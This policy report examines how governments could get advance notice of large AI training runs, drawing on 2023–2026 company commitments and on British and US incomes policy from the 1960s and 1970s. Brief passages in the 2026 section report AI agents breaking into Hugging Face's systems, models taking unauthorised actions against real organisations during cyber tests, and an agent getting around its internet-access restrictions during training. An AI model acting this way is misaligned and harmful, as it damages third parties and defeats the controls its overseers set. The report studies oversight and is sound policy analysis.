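# Advance Notice of Large AI Training Runs: Voluntary Guidelines, Non-Statutory Norms and Statutory Pre-Notification

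## What advance notice of a training run is, and three ways to secure it

Advance notice of a training run, or pre-notification, means telling a public authority about the training of a large AI model before the training starts. Companies in other industries have followed similar rules for decades, such as when they plan a merger or want to sell a new chemical, but the practice is new in AI. Until late 2023, the U.S. federal government usually learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it to the public, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An executive order by President Biden then required companies to report current and planned large training runs. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A government that wants advance notice can invite companies to give it, pressure them to do so, or require it by law, and it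 can add a power to make them wait before training.

### What a large training run involves

The AI models at issue are very large networks of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the network examples, measure how far its output falls from the target, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers begin with pre-training, which uses a large and varied body of data to give the model its general knowledge. Post-training follows, and includes practice on narrower tasks and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The term "training run" covers any computation that produces a model or changes it substantially, including later reinforcement learning.

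The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2, an early language model from the American company OpenAI, at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Lawmakers use this measure to set a compute threshold, the amount above which a legal duty or a commitment applies. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the threshold in the law or bill under discussion.

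Very large training runs are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Belfield expected regulators to deal with five to ten very large companies, and thought frontier runs would happen only once or twice a year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington research institute, cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 had counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number may be higher, because an outside tally can only include models whose compute somebody can estimate.

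A run on this scale takes long preparation. The developer has to secure chips, electricity and engineers, and choose the model's design and the amount of training data. Those last two choices largely determine how much compute the run will use. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers already estimate this when they plan a run. The drafters of the European Union's AI Act relied on the same fact when they wrote of "the upfront allocation of compute resources". For example, Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises an April 2025 OpenAI podcast in which a speaker said the GPT-4.5 project had started about two years earlier and recalled that "we kind of knew that we had a big new cluster coming online".

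The finished model's abilities are much harder to predict. General performance rises fairly predictably with compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and developers may miss them even after training. Tests on a finished model do not reliably predict how it will perform or what harm it could do in real use. So a developer giving notice can state roughly how big the run will be but can only make an informed guess about how dangerous the resulting model will be.

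Even the size of a training run is less certain in advance than it used to be. The *International AI Safety Report* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use. A developer can presumably decide to extend post-training after seeing early results, long after any notice of the original plan.

### Guideline, norm and duty

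A government can obtain notice under standards that vary considerably in strength. They differ in who sets them, whom they bind, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| | Who sets the standard | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guideline | A company, an industry body or a government | Companies that adopt it, for as long as they choose | No penalty from the state; perhaps a loss of reputation |
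| Non-statutory norm | A government, without a law behind it | Nobody in law; in practice, companies on which the government can put pressure | Public criticism, lost contracts, or legislation |
| Statutory duty | A legislature, or an authority acting under its laws | Every company that fits the legal definition | Fines, court orders or other legal penalties |

Developers' safety frameworks describe how they will manage the risks of their models. The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Where no law requires these frameworks, they are voluntary guidelines, and a company can drop its framework without penalty from the state.

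The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to classify. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it created no new regulatory requirements, though legislation might follow. Its text alone makes it a guideline. But a president signed it and called it "morally binding", so a company that abandoned it would be publicly defying him, and non-statutory norms rest on that kind of pressure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of commitments: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commits a company to notifying the government before training begins.

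An arrangement called voluntary can therefore involve a good deal of pressure. In June 2026, CSIS notes, the Trump administration set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models before release. The same month, it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from accessing two models made by Anthropic, an American company. Whether or not the government intended the controls as pressure, a company deciding whether to join the framework had reason to keep them in mind.

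Biden's 2023 executive order came close to a statutory requirement, because companies had to comply. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), they had to provide information on training activities, on who held the model's weights, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But the duty lasted less than fifteen months, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without the legislative vote needed to repeal a statute.

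Some arrangements combine voluntary and statutory elements. In the European Union, a company may decline to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

### The ladder of powers

Rules differ in how firmly they bind companies and, separately, in what they let an authority do once it has the information. The weakest powers come with notice after the fact, when the company reports a run that is already over. Officials can then ask questions, test the model and keep a record of who has trained what, but they have no say in how the run was conducted. If a thief has already copied the weights, the report comes too late to prevent it.

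Advance notice tells the authority about a training run before it starts, which gives the authority time to prepare. It can arrange for specialists to test the model, ask how the company will protect the weights, and raise objections while the plan can still change. Belfield suggests that the notice could eventually become a full risk assessment, with evidence on expected capabilities, security details and a testing plan, similar to the case a nuclear plant operator has to make that its plant is acceptably safe. This would make the notice more informative, but it wouldn't give the authority any new power. The company could still start on the day it planned, even if officials objected.

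A standstill, or waiting period, removes that freedom for a fixed time after the notice, giving the authority guaranteed time to read and respond. Such systems commonly use clearance by silence, meaning the company may begin if the authority has not objected by the deadline. The legislature can add a delaying power to let the authority extend the standstill or suspend the activity for a limited time. A power to suspend can also exist on its own. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development by emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An authority would struggle to use such a power without knowing about the training run.

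Under licensing, the company may begin only after express approval, so an overworked or hesitant authority blocks a run by doing nothing, whereas under clearance by silence its inaction would let the run go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer would file a Training Authorization Application that fully specifies the model's architecture and training data and gives a precise figure for the number of operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in committee in the US Congress, would also require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. Belfield compares such approval to what regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

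Notice alone can rest on a voluntary guideline, a non-statutory norm or a statutory duty. A company could also promise to wait before starting a training run, but it could drop that promise when waiting became expensive. Requirements that go beyond notice therefore probably need a statute.

### Why before training and not before release

A company may use a model for months before it wants to release it, so notice at release could come late, even though that is the simplest time to ask for it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) traces several cases. GPT-4 spent roughly six months in internal use and testing. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7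 April. Anthropic did not plan to make that model generally available, so a rule tied to general release might never have applied to it.

Internal models can also have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, which the public never touches. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this stage "appears absent". That is less true now that laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice have begun to deal with internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found that policymakers still lacked the information to measure the risks well.

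Strictly, this argument supports notice before internal use, which a developer could give on the last day of training. But the start of internal use is harder to identify than the start of the run, because staff can use an intermediate version before anybody declares the model finished. Delaney and colleagues mention that intermediate versions of Mythos Preview without safeguards existed during training.

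The risk of theft is a more direct reason for early notice. Model weights are worth stealing as soon as they encode something useful, and a thief who has them can strip out the safeguards and run the model beyond the developer's reach. Security therefore has to be in place before the run, and an authority can't ask about it in time unless it knows the run is coming. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would find a model in internal use no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. Even so, the case for early notice holds as long as there is a period when the model could be stolen and the authority does not know it exists.

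The timing of a company's spending is another reason to seek notice before a run. Once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, it has a finished product and a strong reason to resist an official who asks it to hold back. Before the run, it can still change the data, the security or the size of the model at modest cost. Much of the spending comes before the run, however, which somewhat weakens this argument. OpenAI, for example, had planned GPT-4.5 around a new cluster of chips before it started training. A company can use a cluster for something else, but a long delay would still leave expensive equipment idle or doing less valuable work.

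The main objection to such early notice is that nobody yet knows much about the model's risks. The notice can describe the model's inputs, but the danger comes from its capabilities. Pistillo and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, accept that compute is an imprecise guide to risk and would use a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms made raw compute matter less. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed.

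This objection is stronger against licensing than against plain advance notice. An official who receives a notice doesn't have to decide anything, so incomplete information does little harm, and the company can add to it as training proceeds. Someone could therefore accept the objection and still support plain notice. Under licensing, officials must decide whether to allow the training run when most of the evidence they need does not exist yet. The objection applies in part to a standstill, which gives officials time to check security and testing plans that exist before training, but a few more weeks of waiting will not show them what an untrained model can do.

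### Notice and limits

A company with a duty to give notice may train as large a model as it likes, provided it reports the run in time. A limit on compute, by contrast, forbids runs above a certain size, and a limit on capability forbids systems that can do certain things. Legislators can combine notice with limits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would prohibit superintelligent systems and require a licence for certain less capable ones.

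Notice can still help enforce a limit on compute. If every large run has to be listed before it starts, and data centres report how heavily customers use their chips, officials can spot a large computation that isn't on the list. They can then act on the missing notice without first proving that the run broke the limit. Belfield would have the government halt unnotified frontier runs for that reason alone. Officials can also check the declared figure later, and Pistillo and colleagues observe that companies renting out computing power already bill by the chip-hour, which is most of what the check requires.

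Notice helps less when the limit is on capability. Nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will have a forbidden skill, so the authority can at most use notice to learn which models to test and when testing could begin.

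## Voluntary commitments by AI developers: how they bind and how they were kept

A government can get advance notice of training runs without passing a law if developers promise to give it. AI companies have made several public promises to governments since 2023, but none of the main ones includes notice before training, so there is no direct evidence of whether companies would keep such a promise. The closest evidence is how they treated the promises they did make, and what they did in 2026 when caution put them at a disadvantage.

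### What holds a company to its word

A company that breaks a public promise to a government risks its reputation with officials, investors and the press. The size of the risk depends on how likely somebody is to notice. Outsiders can see a released model and ask about safety tests if there is no sign of them, but they probably won't know that a training run has begun if the company skips the advance notice.

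Customers can reward good conduct, at least when they can see some mark of approval. The federal government's new review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that some in the companies that make these models worry that customers will therefore prefer closed models with the government's approval.

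Staff can also press a developer to keep its promises, because it depends on researchers who could work for a rival. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the technology. Neither event concerned a broken promise, but both suggest that staff would publicly criticize an employer that broke a promise about safety.

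The prospect of a law may also lead a company to keep a promise so that legislators see no need to act, or to adopt a practice early because it expects it to become compulsory. Several bills in Congress would make access to models compulsory, though Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November 2026 that none had passed. This pressure weakens when a government looks unlikely to legislate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms for the industry in September 2026 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

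### When keeping a promise costs a lead

These pressures have to outweigh what a company gains by breaking its promise. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to wait a month before a large training run so officials can comment on the plan. If they start at the same time, each earns 10, in arbitrary units. A company that starts while its rival waits gains a lead, which moves 4 units from the rival to itself. Each company that waits also makes a serious accident slightly less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each company because an accident at either would hurt the whole industry.

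| | B waits | B starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns 12, B earns 12 | A earns 7, B earns 15 |
| **A starts at once** | A earns 15, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by starting at once, because the lead is worth 4 and the lost safety only 1. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both start and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 12 each if both had waited.

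The numbers are invented, but they help show what would change the result. If a company that broke the promise would lose more than 3 in customers, staff and goodwill, it does better to wait whatever its rival does. But it suffers that loss only if somebody finds out. With a one in four chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed 12, which is everything a company earns when both wait. So a way of checking whether runs have started could do as much to make companies keep the promise as a harsher public reaction.

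Repetition can also give companies a reason to keep their promises. Suppose A and B face this choice run after run, and each will permanently stop waiting once the other has broken its promise. A company that breaks its promise then gains 3 once and loses 2 on every later run, so it does better to keep its word if it values each run at least 60 per cent as much as the one before. A company that expects the next model to settle the race would value later runs much less than that. Belfield also thought frontier runs might happen only once or twice a year, in which case retaliation would come slowly.

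A voluntary promise to give notice looks much easier to keep than a voluntary promise to wait. The lead in the example comes from a month's wait. A company that may start training the same day it sends a notice gives up almost no lead, so even a modest concern for its reputation might be enough to make it comply. It would still have to reveal commercially sensitive plans and perhaps answer awkward questions.

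A third developer that has promised nothing makes waiting harder for A and B, because it can take the lead even if both keep their word. A and B could try to negotiate a wider agreement, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to mediate such talks or grant a narrow exemption for them, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

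### What companies have promised governments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and protecting unreleased weights. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

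These commitments concern the period before release. Under the safety principle in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies must make sure products are safe before introducing them. No commitment mentions notice of a training run, and the scope would have suited such notice badly because a company can't be sure before training that a model will fall within it. The July version covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

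The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover training. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and Mistral AI from France. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories undertake to assess the risks of their models, including before and during training where appropriate, and not to develop a model at all if they can't keep its risks below thresholds they have set. But each company makes that assessment itself, and it should share some details with its home government only "as appropriate", so it can wait until a training run is over before disclosing anything.

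Testing agreements give officials access to a model. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda of understanding that let it examine their models for risks before and after public release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests leading models. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Such tests can evidently reveal serious problems, but only once there is a model to test. An institute may learn of a release some weeks ahead because it has to schedule its work, but it has no similar reason to hear about a training run that hasn't started.

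President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It also focuses on finished or nearly finished models. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, who may get it before the public does. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

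The order could involve the government earlier by letting developers ask officials whether a model still under development would count as covered. A company could use that conversation to mention a run it was planning. But the answer depends on the model's cyber capabilities, which can't be measured before training.

The detailed framework that followed in August seems to have moved the government's first look at a model to later in development. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints saved during training. This makes sense for testing, since officials want to examine what customers will use, but it does not help them ask about the security of the weights during training.

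Outsiders also cannot easily tell who is complying. The administration did not publish the framework, and a person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined which models the framework covers. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model, but another company could have quietly declined with little risk to its public reputation.

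A company might still fear the government, which knows who has taken part. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text gives him little support, but a company that remembered the June export controls on Anthropic's models might not want to risk refusing. Governments relied on similar worries when they pressed employers to hold down pay without a law.

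Taking part may also involve more than providing access, because the framework reportedly limits employees' own use of the model during the review. A developer whose researchers rely on their newest model would then lose some of its help for up to a month. That kind of loss makes the payoff table's promise to wait hard to keep.

The White House Accord covers training more explicitly. Its technical controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training. But according to Business Standard, the internal team and the outside auditor report to the company's board committee, not to the government. The auditor might learn of a planned run through its work, but the Accord does not require it to pass that on.

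On 3 December 2026 the administration and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set dates for some of the commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January too. The dates let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the quality of the audit will be much harder to judge, because the Accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards together.

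### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their promises to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 judgments and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

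The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed a year after the others, scored lowest with 13.3. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what they committed to.

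A company that tested its models before 2023 and continued afterwards would score well even if the commitments had changed nothing. The study does not compare signatories' scores with those of companies that did not sign, or with scores from before the signing, so it cannot separate the effect of the commitments from the companies' existing habits.

Companies did best where compliance also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, and none earned full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The individual scores fit the lower figure, since three companies scored two-thirds and the remaining two could have scored at most one-third each.

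The indicator closest to advance notice was sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for it, through their agreements with the US institute. There was no public evidence that the other 14 companies had kept the promise to share information. All 16 belonged to a consortium that the institute had set up, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to share confidential information with the government.

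A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. Some also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. It is harder to see why a company would hide the fact that it shares information with a government, though an agreement with that government might prevent it from saying so. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

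Some commitments were hard to score partly because of their wording. Companies promised "generally" to advance privacy and protect children, and careful readers could disagree about what would count as keeping that promise. A promise of advance notice would be easier to score if it specified a compute threshold and a deadline. Anyone who knew when a run began could compare that date with the date of the notice, but the start date would be hard to learn.

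The chemical industry has a longer record of regulating itself. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices for its members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the US government. Members did not improve faster than the others, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

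Companies chose whether to join the association, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It is still better evidence than anyone has for AI, because King and Lenox could measure what plants released without relying on the programme's own account. They could do this only because a law required plants to report those figures. A voluntary notice scheme for training runs would have no such independent record unless someone, perhaps the data centres, reported large computations separately.

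AI companies have suggested something stronger than Responsible Care. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), leading developers proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and can fine or expel its members. An AI body with the same powers would answer King and Lenox's main criticism. But American law requires most brokers to join the Authority, so an AI body with compulsory membership would probably need a statute too.

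### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

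This roughly matches the payoff table's prediction. A company well ahead of its rivals can wait and keep its lead, but one level with them loses by waiting alone. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. Still, the change shows how little a government could rely on such a pledge, because the company could rewrite it on its own and the new version excuses Anthropic in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

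Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work while rivals were free to continue. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had breached outside organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

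OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The August pause had a set length, but this time OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

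These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the payoff table, because they show that a developer will sometimes accept delay without being ordered to. But in each case something had already gone wrong, and the company could see how another incident would harm it. That is a stronger motive than the shared and uncertain safety benefit in the table. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned run is the closest to a voluntary standstill, because the company delayed the run before it began. OpenAI also chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

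Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. The companies announced their own pauses, and none of the commitments to governments described above gave officials the right to confirm that a particular run had stopped. A partial pause is especially hard to check from outside because a company can keep its chips busy with work that the pause doesn't cover, so even an official who could see a data centre's electricity use might not be able to tell whether the paused work had stopped.

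In September, Amodei proposed a partial remedy, committing Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside teams who would have desks, company laptops and access close to that of the internal risk staff. Constantin reports that they would be free to publish what they found. They could probably tell whether a pause was real, and might hear about a large run while the company was still planning it. In the payoff table, they would raise the chance of discovery without adding a penalty. But their access depends on another voluntary commitment, which a company that wanted to hide a run would have a reason to withdraw.

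## Pay and price policy in Britain and the United States, 1962–1979

In the 1960s, British ministers also had to rely on promises that companies could withdraw. They asked employers and trade unions to report planned price and pay rises in advance, then passed a law that let them make notice compulsory and delay rises for months. In 1978 a later government tried to enforce a pay limit without a law. Over the same period, the United States moved from published guidelines to compulsory notice by its largest companies. In less than twenty years, the two countries between them tried guidelines, norms and statutory duties on pay and price rises.

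Both countries wanted to slow inflation. When pay rises faster than output, companies' costs go up, they charge more, and their workers ask for higher pay to keep up. A government can break this cycle by cutting its spending or raising interest rates, but people lose their jobs. An incomes policy, which restrains pay and often prices directly, promised lower inflation with less unemployment. In Britain, the gap between the growth of incomes and the growth of production came to £2,800 million over the four years from 1961 to 1964, according to figures that a minister, Lord Shepherd, gave in Parliament (Hansard, 1966).

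### Early warning by agreement

The Labour government that took office in 1964 first sought the consent of employers and unions. Employers' organisations and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, signed a joint Statement of Intent that December. In 1965 the government set up the National Board for Prices and Incomes, an independent body that examined particular pay and price increases and published reasoned reports. The reports attracted attention but were not binding.

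The Board could examine a rise in time only if the government knew about it. A policy paper of November 1965 introduced "early warning", under which manufacturers of listed goods would tell the government before raising prices, while unions and managements would report pay claims to the TUC and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the main employers' body. George Brown, the minister in charge, wanted to spare small firms the paperwork. Hansard's *Price Increases Early Warning* records him saying that he would not necessarily expect notice from a manufacturer whose turnover was quite small for its industry.

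At this stage a company could ignore the Board. In April 1966 the Board published its final report on road haulage, where labour costs were rising. It concluded that the industry had to re-examine its working efficiency or the government's prices policy would be thwarted, according to Commercial Motor's *Prices Board Urge Efficiency* (1966). The Board wanted employers and unions to consider its proposals quickly, but could not make either act on them.

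Brown soon sought legal powers, presenting a bill in February 1966 for compulsory notice and temporary standstills (Hansard 1966). The government had therefore planned a statutory backstop months before the emergency caused by the run on the pound in July. An election interrupted the bill, and a new version became law on 12 August. By then Lord Shepherd was conceding that early warning had not had all the success it deserved, which he blamed on heavy pressures in the economy rather than on the TUC or the CBI.

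### Notice and delay under the 1966 Act

Part II of the Prices and Incomes Act 1966 contained the powers over notice and delay. They took effect only if both Houses of Parliament approved an order, which lasted twelve months and which Parliament could renew. Even then, nobody had to give notice until ministers made a further order for a particular section of industry, as the minister Frederick Lee explained in Hansard's *Prices and Incomes Act 1966 Part II* (1967).

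Under such an order, a company planning a price rise, or the parties to a pay settlement, would have to notify the government and then wait 30 days. If ministers did nothing in that time, the rise could go ahead. If they referred it to the Board, the standstill continued until the Board reported or three months had passed since the referral, whichever came first. The rise could then go ahead whatever the Board had concluded, so the longest delay was about four months.

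The three-month limit also protected companies and workers from delays by the Board, because under the 1966 Act a late report did not prolong a standstill. The Board normally had to publish within three months, but ministers could give it longer. The London Gazette (1966), the government's official journal, records that they did so for an inquiry into productivity agreements.

Ministers also had a statutory power to delay an increase, even if they had not made notice compulsory. If they referred a rise to the Board, they could direct the parties not to put it into effect for the same three months, however ministers had heard about it.

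An employer who paid a forbidden increase during a standstill committed an offence, as did anyone who took industrial action to force the payment. In Hansard (1968), the opposition peer Lord Erroll warned that trade unionists could face severe fines and ultimately prison. Lord Beswick, for the government, replied that a trade unionist would have to be "very clever indeed" to get himself into prison, and that the basic sanction fell on employers.

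The government used Part IV of the Act before Part II. After the July crisis it announced a general six-month freeze on pay and prices, followed by six months of severe restraint, and in October 1966 it activated the stronger temporary powers in Part IV to back this up. The freeze limited increases, so its success or failure is not evidence about notice. Part IV expired on 11 August 1967, and Part II came into force the next day.

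### Longer delays, rarely imposed

Part II had an obvious gap, since a company could wait three months and then ignore an adverse report. The *Prices and Incomes Act 1967* let ministers continue a standstill for up to six months from the referral, but only if the Board had reported against the increase. Michael Stewart, the minister who introduced it, called this limit an essential principle, under which the government could be more lenient than the Board but never more hostile (Hansard, *Prices and Incomes No 2 Bill*). Ministers could also reverse a price or wage increase made without notice or against the Board's advice.

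The *Prices and Incomes Act, 1968* lengthened the delay again. Barbara Castle, by then the responsible minister, described the new maximum as twelve months overall (Hansard, *Prices and Incomes Bill*). Ministers still needed a recommendation from the Board.

| Act | Wait after notice | Delay after referral to the Board | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 30 days | Until the Board reported, or three months | About 4 months |
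| 1967 | 30 days | Up to six months, if the Board reported against the increase | About 7 months |
| 1968 | 30 days | Longer still, if the Board recommended it | 12 months |

A case from the seaside town of Great Yarmouth shows how the final version worked. On 4 September 1968 the town's bus workers won a bonus of ten shillings (half a pound) a week because more buses had run without a conductor that summer. Castle's department referred the award to the Board on 10 September, and the referral stopped payment. The Board reported against the bonus on 6 December, four days before the three months ran out. A week later, in The London Gazette (1968), the department proposed to continue the standstill until 9 August 1969 and gave employers and unions until 27 December to object. The proposed end date was eleven months after the referral, and adding the 30 days that could come before a referral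 gives the twelve months Castle described.

Such a delay could cost workers money permanently. Under the 1967 Act, an employer could choose to make up the lost pay once the standstill ended, but workers could not sue for it. Without that rule, a standstill would have done little more than postpone the pay, and both sides could have agreed an increase knowing that workers would eventually receive it in full.

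The government rarely had to order anyone to wait. In May 1968 Castle reported that it had never made an order requiring notice or used the penal clauses. In two years it had referred about 80 cases to the Board, roughly half of them about pay, and had needed to order an employer not to pay in only three. By July there had been five statutory pay standstills, according to Lord Beswick. One covered municipal bus workers across the country, whose settlement the government referred on 27 January 1968. It held up the settlement for the full six months the 1967 Act allowed, until 26 July, and then amended its order to extend the delay.

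Castle estimated that voluntary early warning and other government reviews together covered about 70 per cent of the spending measured by the retail price index. She said manufacturers had dropped or deferred increases in the price of bread, biscuits, cement and other goods after talks with ministries.

It is hard to know how much the reserve powers contributed to this. Early warning began before the Act, and many companies might have continued to give notice without it. Ministers thought the powers mattered because they reassured companies that were already willing to cooperate. As Stewart put it, a company that cooperated should not end up worse off than one that refused. Companies A and B in the payoff table above have the same worry. A power to delay B makes it safer for A to keep its word, so ministers may be able to influence many companies while giving orders to very few.

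Some Labour members of Parliament thought legal powers would weaken voluntary cooperation. Eric Heffer argued that they made it much harder for the TUC to run its own voluntary review of pay claims. Castle replied that she had seen no evidence of this. The TUC asked the government not to activate Part II, but it also resolved to continue its own scheme whether or not ministers activated it. That suggests the powers strained cooperation without ending it, at least at first.

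When the opposition proposed keeping compulsory notice of price rises but removing the standstill, Lord Beswick dismissed the remaining power as a "shadow power" with no real relevance. He had a point about inflation, because notice alone does not stop a price rise. But by Castle's account some companies gave way after talks alone, so even notice without a standstill had some value, because it gave officials a chance to argue before a company had printed its new price list.

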